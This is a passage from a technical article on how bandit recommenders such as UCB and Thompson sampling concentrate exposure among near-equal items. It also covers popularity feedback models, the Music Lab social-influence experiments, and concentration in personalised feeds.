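| 4.9% | 1 million | 57% | 43% | more than the whole run |
| 4.9% | 100 million | 86.5% | 13.5% | 1.7% |

Two items get nearly equal exposure when the gap between their click rates is much smaller than about √(ln n / n), where n is the number of impressions, and one clearly wins when the gap is much larger. This threshold is 0.37 percentage points for a million impressions and 0.04 for a hundred million. An album whose click rate is 0.1 percentage points below the leader's could therefore get more than two fifths of the first million front-page impressions, and it would lose most of that share only over a much longer run.

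UCB loses clicks by showing B so often. If B has a 4% click rate, the 114,000 impressions it gets out of a million lose about 1,140 clicks, or 2.3% of what A alone would have drawn. Kalvit and Zeevi also work out the gap in click rates at which UCB loses the most, which for a million impressions is about 0.7 percentage points, with a loss of about 1,190 clicks. When the gap is smaller, the worse item gets more impressions, but each one loses less.

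These shares are asymptotic approximations, derived for n growing without limit while the gap shrinks to match. Kalvit and Zeevi show that actual shares approach the formula extremely slowly. For two equal items with a 5% click rate, a rough calculation from the same balancing argument shows A's share typically deviating from 50% by 3 percentage points after a million impressions, and still by about 2.5 points after a hundred million.

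The results also depend on ρ, which must be above 1 for the proof to hold. With ρ at 1.1, A's share in the first row of the table rises from 89% to 92%. Platforms that reduce the bonus to get more clicks will see more concentration than the table shows.

### Equal items and the luck of the draw

If two items have exactly the same click rate, regret is zero however the algorithm divides impressions between them, so regret theorems do not determine the split. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that under UCB each item's share tends to one half. With any number of equal items and a large enough exploration coefficient ρ, each gets an equal share.

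Thompson sampling, by contrast, can split impressions between equal items in almost any proportion. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) simulated two items that both had a click rate of 50%. Thompson sampling allocated 5,000 impressions between them in each of 20,000 runs, and the number that went to one item varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000.

The reason is easiest to see when every showing succeeds, so that both click rates are 100%. Thompson sampling starts with a flat distribution for each item. After a showings of A and b showings of B, all successful, its distribution for A is Beta(a + 1, 1). The largest of a + 1 random numbers, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1, has this same distribution. Likewise, the draw for B behaves like the largest of b + 1 such numbers. A therefore wins the next round if the largest of all a + b + 2 numbers is one of A's.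 Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one ball of each colour, and after each random draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If A has had 8 of the first 10 showings, its chance of getting the next one is 9/12, or 75%, because it has more recorded successes than B, even though B has never failed.

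The same formula gives the probability of every possible split. Multiplying the chances round by round shows that any particular sequence of n showings in which A appears k times has probability k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance that A gets exactly k showings is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n, which means all splits are equally likely. One of the items gets at least 90% of the exposure in a fifth of runs, and the item shown more often gets 75% on average. Unlike a greedy system, this one never drops the other item entirely, but the imbalance lasts because each item's chance of the next showing is close to its share so far.

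The outcome reverses when no showing ever succeeds. The distribution for A is then Beta(1, a + 1), which is the distribution of the smallest of a + 1 random numbers. A has the higher draw if the smallest number overall belongs to B, and the chance of that is

(b + 1) / (a + b + 2)

The item with fewer showings is now more likely to get the next one. If A has had 60 showings and B 40, A's chance of being shown next is 40%, whereas it would be 60% if every showing succeeded. Each failure counts against the item shown, so the split tends to move back toward even. After 10,000 rounds, A's share would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of one half.

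Real click rates are closer to zero than to 100%, which suggests that Thompson sampling should at first divide exposure fairly evenly on a shop's front page. Most impressions end without a click, and each of these pushes the system towards the other item. Kalvit and Zeevi prove only the two extreme cases, but they report that in simulations the split spreads out rapidly as the click rate moves away from zero. The split probably depends more on the number of clicks than on the number of impressions. Two products that each sell to one visitor in 10,000 could share exposure quite evenly for tens of thousands of impressions, by which time two songs with a click rate of 5% will have drawn hundreds of clicks.

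### Why more data do not even out the split

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, trace the imbalance to a feedback loop. For the normal-distribution version of the algorithm, they write the chance of showing A next as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and z is the difference between the two estimates divided by its standard error.

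Suppose items A and B both have a true click rate of 5%, and each has received 500,000 impressions. A might have drawn 25,150 clicks and B 24,850. Chance could easily produce this difference of 300 clicks, which is about 1.4 standard errors. But Thompson sampling would now give A about 92% of the impressions, since Φ(1.4) is about 0.92. With more data, the random error in the estimates and the width of the distributions from which the algorithm draws would shrink at the same rate, so the gap would stay about as large when measured in standard errors.

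The same record would barely change how UCB divides impressions. Its bonus for each item would be 0.74 percentage points, about twelve times the difference between the estimates. If the estimates did not change, A would get about 90,000 extra impressions before its bonus had fallen enough to offset its higher estimate. A's share would then be 54%.

Han describes the resulting split exactly for the normal-distribution version with any fixed number of items. If several items tie for best, their exposure shares stay random even in the limit. Two linked equations give the distribution of these shares. The first moves each item's share towards its current chance of being shown. The second tracks the item's accumulated luck, which fades as data accumulate while new responses add to it. For a given form of random draw, the limiting distribution depends only on how many items tie, not on their common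 click rate or the variance of responses. In simulations with three and four tied items, the actual shares closely matched this distribution.

The equations also imply that an imbalance can reverse, but only slowly, because it changes with the logarithm of the number of impressions. An advantage that built up over the first million impressions may need several million more to disappear, which makes it effectively permanent for a song that spends only a few weeks on the front page.

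Han's theorem does not cover the version with Beta distributions that is usually used for clicks, and Han leaves a full analysis of it as an open problem. The feedback that Yan and Zhong describe should still occur in this version once each item has drawn many clicks, because the Beta distributions are then nearly normal. Chen and Lu's simulation, which used clicks, also suggests that it does.

### Low regret makes exposure unpredictable

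Statisticians call an algorithm stable if the number of times it shows each item, divided by some non-random number that depends on the length of the run, tends to 1 as the run gets longer. If a stable algorithm repeated the same run, a seller would get nearly the same exposure each time. UCB is stable. Thompson sampling is stable if one item is strictly the best, but not if several tie for best.

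Chen and Lu prove that this kind of unpredictability is a general consequence of low regret. They measure it by the standard deviation of an item's number of impressions across runs, taking the item for which it is largest. Let R be an algorithm's regret on the problem that is worst for it, and S its variability on the problem where exposure varies most. If R grows more slowly than time, then for long runs

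R × S ≥ (constant) × T^(3/2)

An algorithm is minimax-optimal if its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √T, the slowest growth possible. For such an algorithm, S must grow in proportion to T. Making the run a hundred times longer therefore makes the chance variation in exposure a hundred times larger, so chance determines the same fraction of the impressions as before.

When two items are equally good, symmetry gives each an average of T/2 impressions. To keep regret low, the algorithm must reduce the worse item's average exposure steeply as the gap between them grows. But if the worse item gets g impressions, the algorithm can estimate the gap only to within about 1/√g, so it will sometimes see data typical of a larger gap and cut the item's exposure accordingly. The more steeply average exposure falls with the gap, the more these chance errors make the item's actual exposure vary.

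This also happens when items are only nearly tied. Chen and Lu prove that minimax-optimal algorithms have the largest possible scale of variability on every problem where another item is within about 1/√T of the best. When T is a million impressions, that gap is on the order of 0.1 percentage points. Among thousands of songs or products, many pairs will be that close.

Several refined versions of UCB reach the minimax rate, which the textbook version misses by a factor of √(ln T). Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, prove that nine of them are unstable when all items are identical. The best known is MOSS, whose bonus for an item with n impressions among K items is

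√(max(0, ln(T / (Kn))) / n)

As an item approaches an equal share of the run, the logarithm in its MOSS bonus falls towards zero. With two items and a million rounds, an item with 250,000 impressions has a MOSS bonus of 0.17 percentage points, compared with 1.05 under textbook UCB. MOSS loses fewer clicks in the worst case because it stops exploring sooner, but it also lets random error affect the split.

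In their proof, Praharaj and Khamaru identify one way the imbalance can arise. Suppose there are two items, A and B, and a quarter of the way through the run, B's score is just below the true click rate, while A's score is above that rate and stays there. B's score cannot rise while B gets no impressions, so the system shows only A from then on, and A ends with at least 75% of the exposure. The probability of this does not shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

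The result extends to any rule whose bonus approaches a constant divided by √n, the simplified form that practitioners usually run. The even split that textbook UCB gives equal items may therefore not carry over to deployed systems. The difference may be small if the constant is large. Earlier proofs guarantee stability if the multiplier of 1/√n, measured in standard deviations of a single response, grows faster than √(2 ln ln T), which is only 2.3 at a million rounds and 2.4 at a hundred million.

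Praharaj and Khamaru asked whether any algorithm could be both stable and minimax-optimal, and Chen and Lu's theorem implies that none can. In *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) then proved the same kind of bound for runs of any length, with a constant that does not depend on the number of items. Their bound requires only that worst-case regret stay below a certain fraction of the number of rounds.

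Unstable exposure also makes items harder to compare afterwards. An ordinary 95% confidence interval relies on the error in an estimated click rate falling between −1.96 and +1.96 standard errors 95% of the time. In Han's simulations of two tied items under Thompson sampling, the limits are −2.57 and +1.90, and the median is −0.22. The estimate for a tied item therefore understates its click rate more often than it overstates it, and standard tests will report differences between equal items too often. To check whether its most-shown item has a higher click rate than the others, a platform would need to correct for this or run a separate trial with fixed exposure shares.

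### Steadier exposure, and what it costs

One remedy is to weaken the feedback by widening the distributions from which Thompson sampling draws. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) multiplies the variance of these distributions by a factor γ that grows slowly with the length of the run, which divides z by √γ. In the example with 25,150 and 24,850 clicks, a γ of 13 would reduce A's chance of the next impression from 92% to 65%. The paper proves that two equally good items then end up with equal shares, while worse items get about γ times as many impressions as before.

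Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any fixed number of equally good items and show that γ can grow as slowly as one likes. They also stabilise Thompson sampling by adding a UCB-style bonus to each draw without changing the variance. Both methods give the best items equal shares in the limit but show the worse items more often. Yan and Zhong suggest setting γ to (1 + ln ln T)², which is about 13 for a million rounds. Asymptotically, a worse item would get about eleven times as many impressions in a run of that length.

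In their simulations, which used six items, three of them tied for best, and 5,000 runs for each setting, regret rose by visibly less than the theoretical bounds suggested. Raising γ beyond the suggested value lost more clicks and made exposure only slightly steadier.

A different method starts from EXP3, an algorithm that sets a probability for each item and adjusts it after every response. When items tie, every way of dividing exposure among them yields the same clicks on average, so nothing steers EXP3 towards a particular division. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that rises steeply as any item's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, the single best division gives tied items equal exposure. The method also keeps every item's probability at or above 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. This guarantees each item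 about 1,000 impressions on average over a million rounds, and about 10,000 over a hundred million. Regret increases by a factor that grows only as a power of ln T.

Wang, Ye and Zhong's algorithm modifies UCB so that an item's score can only fall as the system shows it. It uses the lowest score the item has had so far and adds a small term that shrinks with every impression. This limits the effect of a single lucky click on the item's final exposure. The operator can strengthen the extra term to lower the bound on variability, but this raises the bound on regret. The product of the two bounds is within a factor of ln K of the theoretical minimum, where K is the number of items. Chen and Lu's simpler method replaces the logarithm-based bonus in UCB with one that grows faster, and it can also reach any point on the trade-off, up to logarithmic factors.

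How much regret a platform should accept to keep exposure steady depends on how risk-averse its creators are. Chen and Lu model a platform that minimises regret plus the variability of exposure raised to some power, with a higher power representing more risk-averse creators. If the power is above 2, the best policy is to stop learning and rotate the items on a fixed schedule. Rotation has no variability, but its regret grows in proportion to time whenever the items differ.

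Stabilised versions of Thompson sampling increase the platform's regret by giving the worse item impressions it would not otherwise have had. If the gap between the items is fixed, however, the worse item's impressions still grow more slowly than T, so its share tends to zero. Only items that are equal, or too close for the algorithm to tell apart during the run, are guaranteed a substantial share.

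### A simulation with fourteen items

Wang and colleagues, who made the original complaint about winner-takes-all exposure, tested conventional UCB and Thompson sampling on a yeast dataset. It has 2,417 examples, each with one or more of 14 labels, which they treated as the items. In each round the simulation picked an example at random, the algorithm chose a label, and the choice counted as a success if the example had that label. The algorithms ignored the examples' features, so the test was equivalent to having one page for all users.

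After 2,000 rounds, both algorithms were already giving many items less exposure than a split in proportion to merit would. After two million rounds, they gave virtually all exposure to item 11, although item 12 was only slightly worse. Wang and colleagues had tuned both algorithms to make exposure as fair as possible by their own measure, which they designed for the fair algorithms in the same test, so careless tuning does not explain the result.

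The winner had the higher success rate, so this is a case of a small edge rather than a lucky start. Theory also predicts this outcome for a long run with a fixed gap. The size of the gap required depends on the algorithm's settings. By Kalvit and Zeevi's formula, textbook UCB with two items would need a gap of about 3.4 percentage points to give the leader 99% of exposure after two million rounds. With a bonus tuned below the textbook level, a smaller gap would be enough. Wang and colleagues plotted exposure for one typical run, so the plots do not show how much the early division between items 11 and 12 would vary across runs.

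## When popularity itself raises demand

The results so far assume that each item has a fixed click rate. If a lucky start puts B ahead, B's click rate is still 4% and A's is still 5%, so a fair trial at any later date would show that A is better. But when popularity raises demand, B's lead can push its click rate above A's, and the same trial would then show that B is better.

Popularity can raise demand in several ways. Under social proof, people take an item's popularity as a sign of quality, or they want to share what others enjoy. The top slot brings more clicks to whatever item occupies it, but the item loses that advantage when it moves. The audience can also change, as when a news site that does well with liberal articles attracts more liberal readers.

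### Clicks that change the audience

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, model a changing audience. One user arrives in each round and may or may not like each item, but the platform cannot see which. If it shows A to a user who likes A, the user clicks with a fixed probability. A user who does not like A never clicks on it. With two items, the chance that the next user likes A is

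N_A^α / (N_A^α + N_B^α)

where N_A is the number of clicks A has had so far plus a starting value for its initial popularity, and N_B is the same for B. The exponent α sets the strength of the feedback. At α = 0 past clicks have no effect on who arrives, and the model reduces to the standard one.

Suppose 5% of the users who like A click on it, 4% of those who like B click on B, and both starting values are 1. Half of the first users like A and half like B, so A's overall click rate starts at 2.5% and B's at 2%. If B gets the first three clicks by luck, the overall click rates change as follows:

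| Clicks so far (A, B) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.5% and 2.0% | 2.5% and 2.0% | 2.5% and 2.0% |
| 0, 1 | 2.1% and 2.3% | 1.7% and 2.7% | 1.0% and 3.2% |
| 0, 2 | 1.8% and 2.5% | 1.3% and 3.0% | 0.5% and 3.6% |
| 0, 3 | 1.7% and 2.7% | 1.0% and 3.2% | 0.3% and 3.8% |

A single click is enough to put B ahead at all three strengths. An estimate that B has the higher click rate is then accurate for the current audience, and wrong only for the audience the algorithm could have had.

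The platform can still win that audience back by showing A. Starting from the last row, A needs an average of about 207 impressions to catch up at three clicks if α is 1, and about 496 if α is 2. It would need 120 if the audience stayed evenly split.

A platform that already knows which item is best loses fewer clicks when feedback is stronger. If it shows the best item, A, in every round from the start, users who like A gradually replace the others. Over a million rounds, the platform loses about 440 clicks from early users who prefer other items at α = 0.5, about 11 at α = 1 and fewer than 2 at α = 2. Shah and colleagues measure regret against this policy of always showing the best item.

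### Below, at and above α = 1

Shah and colleagues also analyze a platform that shows items at random forever, which separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of the algorithm.

When α is below 1, early luck has no lasting effect. From equal starts, the ratio of A's clicks to B's settles at the ratio of their click rates, raised to the power 1/(1 − α). This gives 1.25 with no feedback, 1.56 at α = 0.5 and 9.3 at α = 0.9. The feedback magnifies A's small edge in every run.

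At α = 1, A still pulls ahead eventually, but the timing depends on luck. A's clicks grow like B's clicks to the power 1.25, multiplied by a random constant. If a bad start makes that constant 0.1, A catches up with B only when each has about 10,000 clicks.

While A has no clicks, its chance of getting the next one shrinks as B's count rises. When α is above 1, that chance shrinks so fast that A may never get a click. In the running example with α = 2, A never gets a click in about 21% of runs, and B never gets one in about 34%. Each item receives half of the impressions throughout, so equal exposure does not prevent one item from taking all the clicks.

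### How UCB can lose the better item

With fixed click rates, UCB recovers from a bad start because it never stops trying A. But Shah and colleagues prove that for every α above zero, there is a positive probability that A never gets a click under standard UCB, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

This happens because UCB waits longer and longer between trials of an item that keeps failing. The number of rounds before the next trial of A grows exponentially with the number of failures in a row. Meanwhile, B collects clicks, so the share of users who like A shrinks exponentially from one trial to the next. Even in an endless series of trials, A can fail every time, because chances of success that shrink this fast can add up to a finite number. The theorem gives no useful figure for the probability that A always fails, which may be very small when the feedback is weak.

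Exploring more does not solve the problem if the exploration is haphazard. If a policy shows items at random for a while and then commits to the one with the most clicks, B can build an audience during the trial. The table compares how regret grows with the number of rounds T, ignoring constants.

| Policy | α below 1 | α = 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | (ln T)² | (ln T)^α |
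| Standard UCB | T | T | T |
| Random trial, then commit | at least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) | at least a power of T (T^0.44 for A and B) | T |

The best possible regret at α = 1 is (ln T)², compared with ln T in the standard model, because exploration now affects which users arrive later. Any good policy must let B collect about ln T clicks to be sure that B is worse than A. Those clicks attract users who like B, and these users keep arriving long after the platform has settled on A.

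Shah and colleagues propose a policy called Balanced Exploration, which comes close to the best possible rate without needing the value of α. It always shows the item with the fewest clicks until every item has reached a target number. After that, it shows only the item that needed the fewest impressions to reach the target. Keeping the click counts level keeps the audience balanced while the platform learns. Weaker items get more impressions than the strongest one during this learning phase, but none afterwards. The policy therefore improves the choice of winner but leaves exposure just as concentrated in the end.

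The target is ln T multiplied by any factor that grows without limit, such as ln ln T. With that factor, the target for a million rounds is 36 clicks per item, which takes roughly 1,440 impressions for A and 1,800 for B. Chance differences are large at that sample size, and B would reach the target in fewer impressions than A in about 17% of runs. The guarantee applies to very long runs, and a platform with near-equal items would need a higher target.

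A refined version drops an item as soon as the data show that it is worse. It matches the best possible rate exactly, but the platform must supply α and each item's initial popularity. In simulations with α = 1 and two items with click rates of 50% and 30%, random trials did about as badly as UCB. Balanced Exploration worked well across settings, whereas the refined version was sensitive to the width of its confidence intervals.

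In many shops, the platform cannot decide what a user tries and can only make an item more attractive. In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) model users who are more likely to choose popular items and a platform that can offer them a payment, such as a coupon, to try a particular item. They prove that the platform can steer users permanently to one item, with total payments that grow more slowly than time, only if the feedback from popularity is strong enough. For feedback of the form N^α, α must be above 1. The platform pays for trials until it has found the best item, keeps paying until that item has produced at least half of all responses, and then stops. After that, the item's popularity is enough to keep attracting users, and both regret and payments grow only with ln T.

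These models leave out a lot. The same number of users arrives whatever the platform shows, so popularity changes the mix of the audience but not its size. Past clicks never lose their influence, though Shah and colleagues note that real users might forget. The models also assume that the platform can't recognise B's fans. If it could, it would have little reason to convert them, since it could show them B.

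### When popularity hides quality

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, study a different problem. In their model an item's quality stays the same, but popularity and position also affect what users pick, and the platform sees only the picks. Each item on the page has a score

d = quality + popularity + position

and the user picks item i with probability

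e^(dᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(dⱼ))

where the sum runs over all items on the page and the 1 stands for picking nothing. The popularity term rises each time users pick the item, until it reaches a ceiling. Quality and the ceiling can differ between users.

On a page with one slot and no position effect, a quality of −2.94 gives A its 5% click rate, and −3.18 gives B its 4%. If B becomes popular and A does not, popularity adds 0.5 to B's score and raises its click rate to 6.4%. A platform that does not account for this boost will conclude that B is better, although A would get 8% if it were equally popular.

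Correcting for popularity is hard because different combinations of quality and popularity can produce the same click rate. An item with a quality of −2.9 and a popularity term of 0.2 has a click rate of 6.3%, as does one with a quality of −3.2 and a popularity term of 0.5. Once both popularity terms have reached their ceilings, further impressions cannot separate the two cases. Tennenholtz and colleagues use this to prove that, for any ranking algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret grows in proportion to time. Regret here is measured in user welfare, the total quality of what users pick, rather than in clicks.

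No amount of exploration can therefore guarantee good results on its own. The platform also needs popularity to sway some users more than others, in a pattern that does not simply mirror their tastes, so that it can compare users and estimate quality and popularity separately. Under a condition of this kind, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the regret of their QP Ranker algorithm grows roughly with √T. The algorithm learns only from pages on which every item has been picked often enough for its popularity to reach the ceiling, and it adds a UCB-style bonus for uncertainty.

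In simulations, the QP Ranker had lower regret than both a greedy version without the bonus and a version that explored but ignored popularity. The version that ignored popularity tended to rank low-quality items higher, and users then picked them more often. A simpler ranker that sorted items by how often users had picked them sometimes promoted good items and sometimes left poor ones at the top, depending on the first picks. This happened even when users cared only about quality and position.

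How much harm concentrated attention does depends on what users value. If they want a good film and use popularity only as a rough guide to quality, they lose out when they pick a popular but worse film. If they also enjoy discussing the film with friends, as in Adler's account of stardom, its popularity is part of its value to them, and a ranker that doesn't separate popularity from quality may serve them reasonably well.

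### The Music Lab

Real platforms run only once, so nobody can see which songs would have become most popular if the early listeners had been different. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times in parallel. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for American teenagers. Participants picked songs from a menu, listened to them, rated them and could then download them.

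The study consisted of two experiments, with 7,149 and 7,192 participants. In each, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column, which was sorted by downloads in the eight worlds.

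Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all songs get the same number of downloads and 0.98 when one of 48 songs gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For the independent group, they compared random halves of about 700 people each. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the averages.

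| | Gini coefficient | Difference in share between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, independent | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Experiment 1, counts visible | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Experiment 2, independent | 0.20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Experiment 2, counts visible and songs sorted | 0.51 | 1.3 percentage points |

The average song had a share of 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. Quality still mattered, since songs that did best with the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and those that did worst rarely did well. The other songs could have almost any level of success.

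The Music Lab used no bandit algorithm. In the first experiment, every participant could choose from all 48 songs, and no rule gave any song a better position. Showing download counts was enough to increase inequality and unpredictability, so social influence can produce both without a learning system. The second experiment is harder to interpret because sorting gave popular songs better positions as well as higher counts. No song came close to taking all the downloads in either experiment.

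Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. They reproduced the results with a simple urn model, related to the one that describes Thompson sampling with two perfect items. When they simulated extending the second experiment from about 2,500 listens to 100,000, the difference between social worlds fell only to 0.83 percentage points, whereas without social influence it almost vanished. More data removes sampling noise without undoing an advantage that people have already acted on.

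### Replications and challenges

The result extends beyond teenagers. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Visible counts again raised inequality and unpredictability. Unpredictability was lower than before, perhaps because these participants listened to about twice as many songs, which gave good songs more chances to be heard. Different songs also did well. For example, a ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

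Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, found the same pattern with computer-generated pictures of imaginary animals. They spread 549 voters over 16 worlds and varied the layout independently of the social information. Showing vote counts and scaling each picture by its votes raised the Gini coefficient by 0.08, from about 0.62. In the list layout, pictures were sorted by votes whether or not the counts were visible, so sorting cannot explain the difference there. The sample was smaller than planned.

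In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 participants chose small pixel drawings and edited them. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 when they could see how often others had chosen each drawing and 0.61 when they could not. Epstein and colleagues found more varied features among the pictures that got votes in the social worlds, but Gautheron and colleagues found that the drawings on offer became more alike. Participants in the Gautheron experiment built on the drawings they chose, so a popular drawing led to many near-copies.

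Epstein and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Antenore and colleagues in which social information did not change people's choices among only ten songs. They suggest that participants could try every song and did not need a shortcut. This explanation fits the finding by Krumme and colleagues that popularity counts influence only what people try, and it implies that social influence matters more in large catalogues.

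Position may matter more than popularity counts. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, ran experiments with online workers and found that social signals affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position and content did. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that unpredictability depends on how a platform uses social influence. If the platform ranks items by quality, social influence turns the best ones into blockbusters, and the market becomes predictable. The platform must then measure quality, which popularity can hide. A market that is unpredictable at the start can also become predictable soon after. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) uses the Music Lab data to forecast winners very early in a market's life, once the first downloads are in.

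Items falsely presented as popular can become popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs then earned the popularity they had falsely been given, although the best ones recovered in the long run. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues report a related experiment on a social news site. Falsely positive ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, whereas users tended to correct falsely negative ones. A lucky start may therefore have a more lasting effect than an unlucky one.

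### Telling the two apart in platform data

If B has nearly all the exposure on a platform, the platform may have stopped showing A after a bad start, which is algorithmic lock-in, or B's popularity may have raised demand for it, which is social reinforcement. Ordinary logs are poor evidence for telling the two apart, because popular items have higher click rates under social reinforcement but also whenever better items become popular. Restarting the system doesn't settle the question either, because both mechanisms can produce a different winner each time.

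A more informative test is to show A and B to randomly chosen users in the same position, which removes the effect of placement. The platform can then hide the popularity counts from a random half of those users. Hiding counts does not undo a change in the audience, so the platform should also analyze users who joined before B took the lead separately. If A is the better item and the social effects are strong enough to reverse the order, the results should be as follows.

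| Who takes part in the trial | Lock-in only | Social proof | Changed audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, counts visible | A ahead | B ahead | B ahead |
| All users, counts hidden | A ahead | A ahead | B ahead |
| Earlier users only, counts hidden | A ahead | A ahead | A ahead |

If B leads in every row, it is most likely better, although fame acquired outside the platform would look the same. A mix of causes is also likely, since an algorithm that favours B gives it the clicks that make it popular. To measure the effect of placement as well, the platform can vary the order of the page. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this by showing 585 people the same posts from a simulated Reddit feed in different orders.

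An easier way to look for underexposed items is to examine what users do after clicking. In the Music Lab, the displayed counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after listening, so a song with few listeners and a high download rate per listen was probably underexposed. An online shop could similarly measure purchases per visit to a product's own page, provided that popularity does not also influence the decision to buy.

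The trial does not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 5% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the platform needs about 6,700 impressions of each item in each row of the table. If A really is better, each impression that goes to A in the trial gains clicks, so the trial loses clicks mainly on platforms where the leader is the better item.

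## Personalised feeds and concentration across the whole audience

If everyone sees the same front page, each slot can have only one winner. Most deployed recommenders personalise, so a song that loses among jazz fans can still win among folk fans. Concentration then has two levels: how narrow each user's feed is, and how unequally items share the impressions of the whole audience. One can rise while the other falls, and much of the dispute about whether recommenders help or hurt obscure items comes from confusing the two.

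### Three groups of listeners and three songs

Suppose a music service has equal numbers of jazz, rock and folk fans, and three songs with these click rates.

| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz fans | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Rock fans | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Folk fans | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| All listeners | 4.7% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

If the service learns a single click rate for each song, it ends up showing A to everyone. A contextual bandit that recognises the groups learns nine click rates and shows each group its favourite. The next table gives the HHI, the sum of squared exposure shares, for these and other allocations.

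| What listeners see | HHI of one listener's feed (average) | HHI across the audience | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.7% |
| 60% A, 20% B and 20% C for everyone | 0.44 | 0.44 | 4.5% |
| Each group's favourite | 1.00 | 0.33 | 7.0% |
| Half A, half the group's favourite | 0.67 | 0.50 | 5.8% |
| Each group's favourite, with jazz fans 80% of the audience | 1.00 | 0.66 | 7.7% |

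If the service starts from the second row, a page weighted towards the bestseller, and then personalises, every listener's feed narrows to one song, while A's share of all impressions falls from 60% to a third. The reverse can also happen. If listeners used to pick only their own favourites and the service begins to mix in A, the song with the most clicks overall, rock and folk fans hear two songs instead of one, yet A's share doubles to two thirds.

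The last row involves neither luck nor shared data. A gets 80% of the impressions because 80% of the listeners like it best.

Personalisation also changes which songs lose exposure. Suppose we add a song D with a click rate of 5% in every group. It has the highest overall click rate, so it would win a page that everyone shares, but a personalised service would stop showing it because it is no group's favourite. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly accurate prediction of what users want does not divide exposure fairly, because ranking magnifies small advantages.

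Early luck has less effect on how exposure is divided overall when each group has its own learner. With greedy learning and one trial impression per song, the first song to get a click usually wins. That song is A in about 57% of runs (8/14) among jazz fans, B in 54% among rock fans, and C in 50% among folk fans. Many listeners therefore get the wrong song, but all three groups settle on the same song in only about 9% of runs, compared with every run when they share one page.

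A separate learner for each listener would need thousands of impressions per item to distinguish items of similar appeal, and no single listener supplies that many. Real systems therefore use data from other users as well. The most common method in online shops is collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar histories have viewed, bought or liked. Sharing data can help, because under the right conditions differences among users give even a greedy contextual bandit enough varied data to learn from. But it also lets one group's early clicks influence what another group is shown.

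### When the feed changes the listener

In the example, folk fans keep their tastes whatever the service plays them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption and study a single user whose interests respond to the recommendations. They distinguish a filter bubble, in which the system serves only a limited selection, from an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the user's interest.

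Their simulated user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

After each showing, the score rises by a small step if the user clicked and falls by the same step if not. The step varies between items, up to 0.01, and is negative for some, so clicking those items makes the user less interested.

An item with a score of 1 and a step of 0.01 starts with a click rate of 73%. Each showing adds about 0.0046 to the score on average, and the gain grows as the score rises. After roughly 280 showings, the score reaches 3 and the click rate reaches 95%. If an item with the same step starts at −1, its click rate tends to fall from 27% to 5%. The final click rates are real, but the system partly caused them, as when popularity changes an audience.

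Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens to the user's interest in any item the system keeps showing forever. For example, it is enough that each showing changes the interest by a bounded amount and that strong interest or dislike tends to grow by at least some fixed amount per showing.

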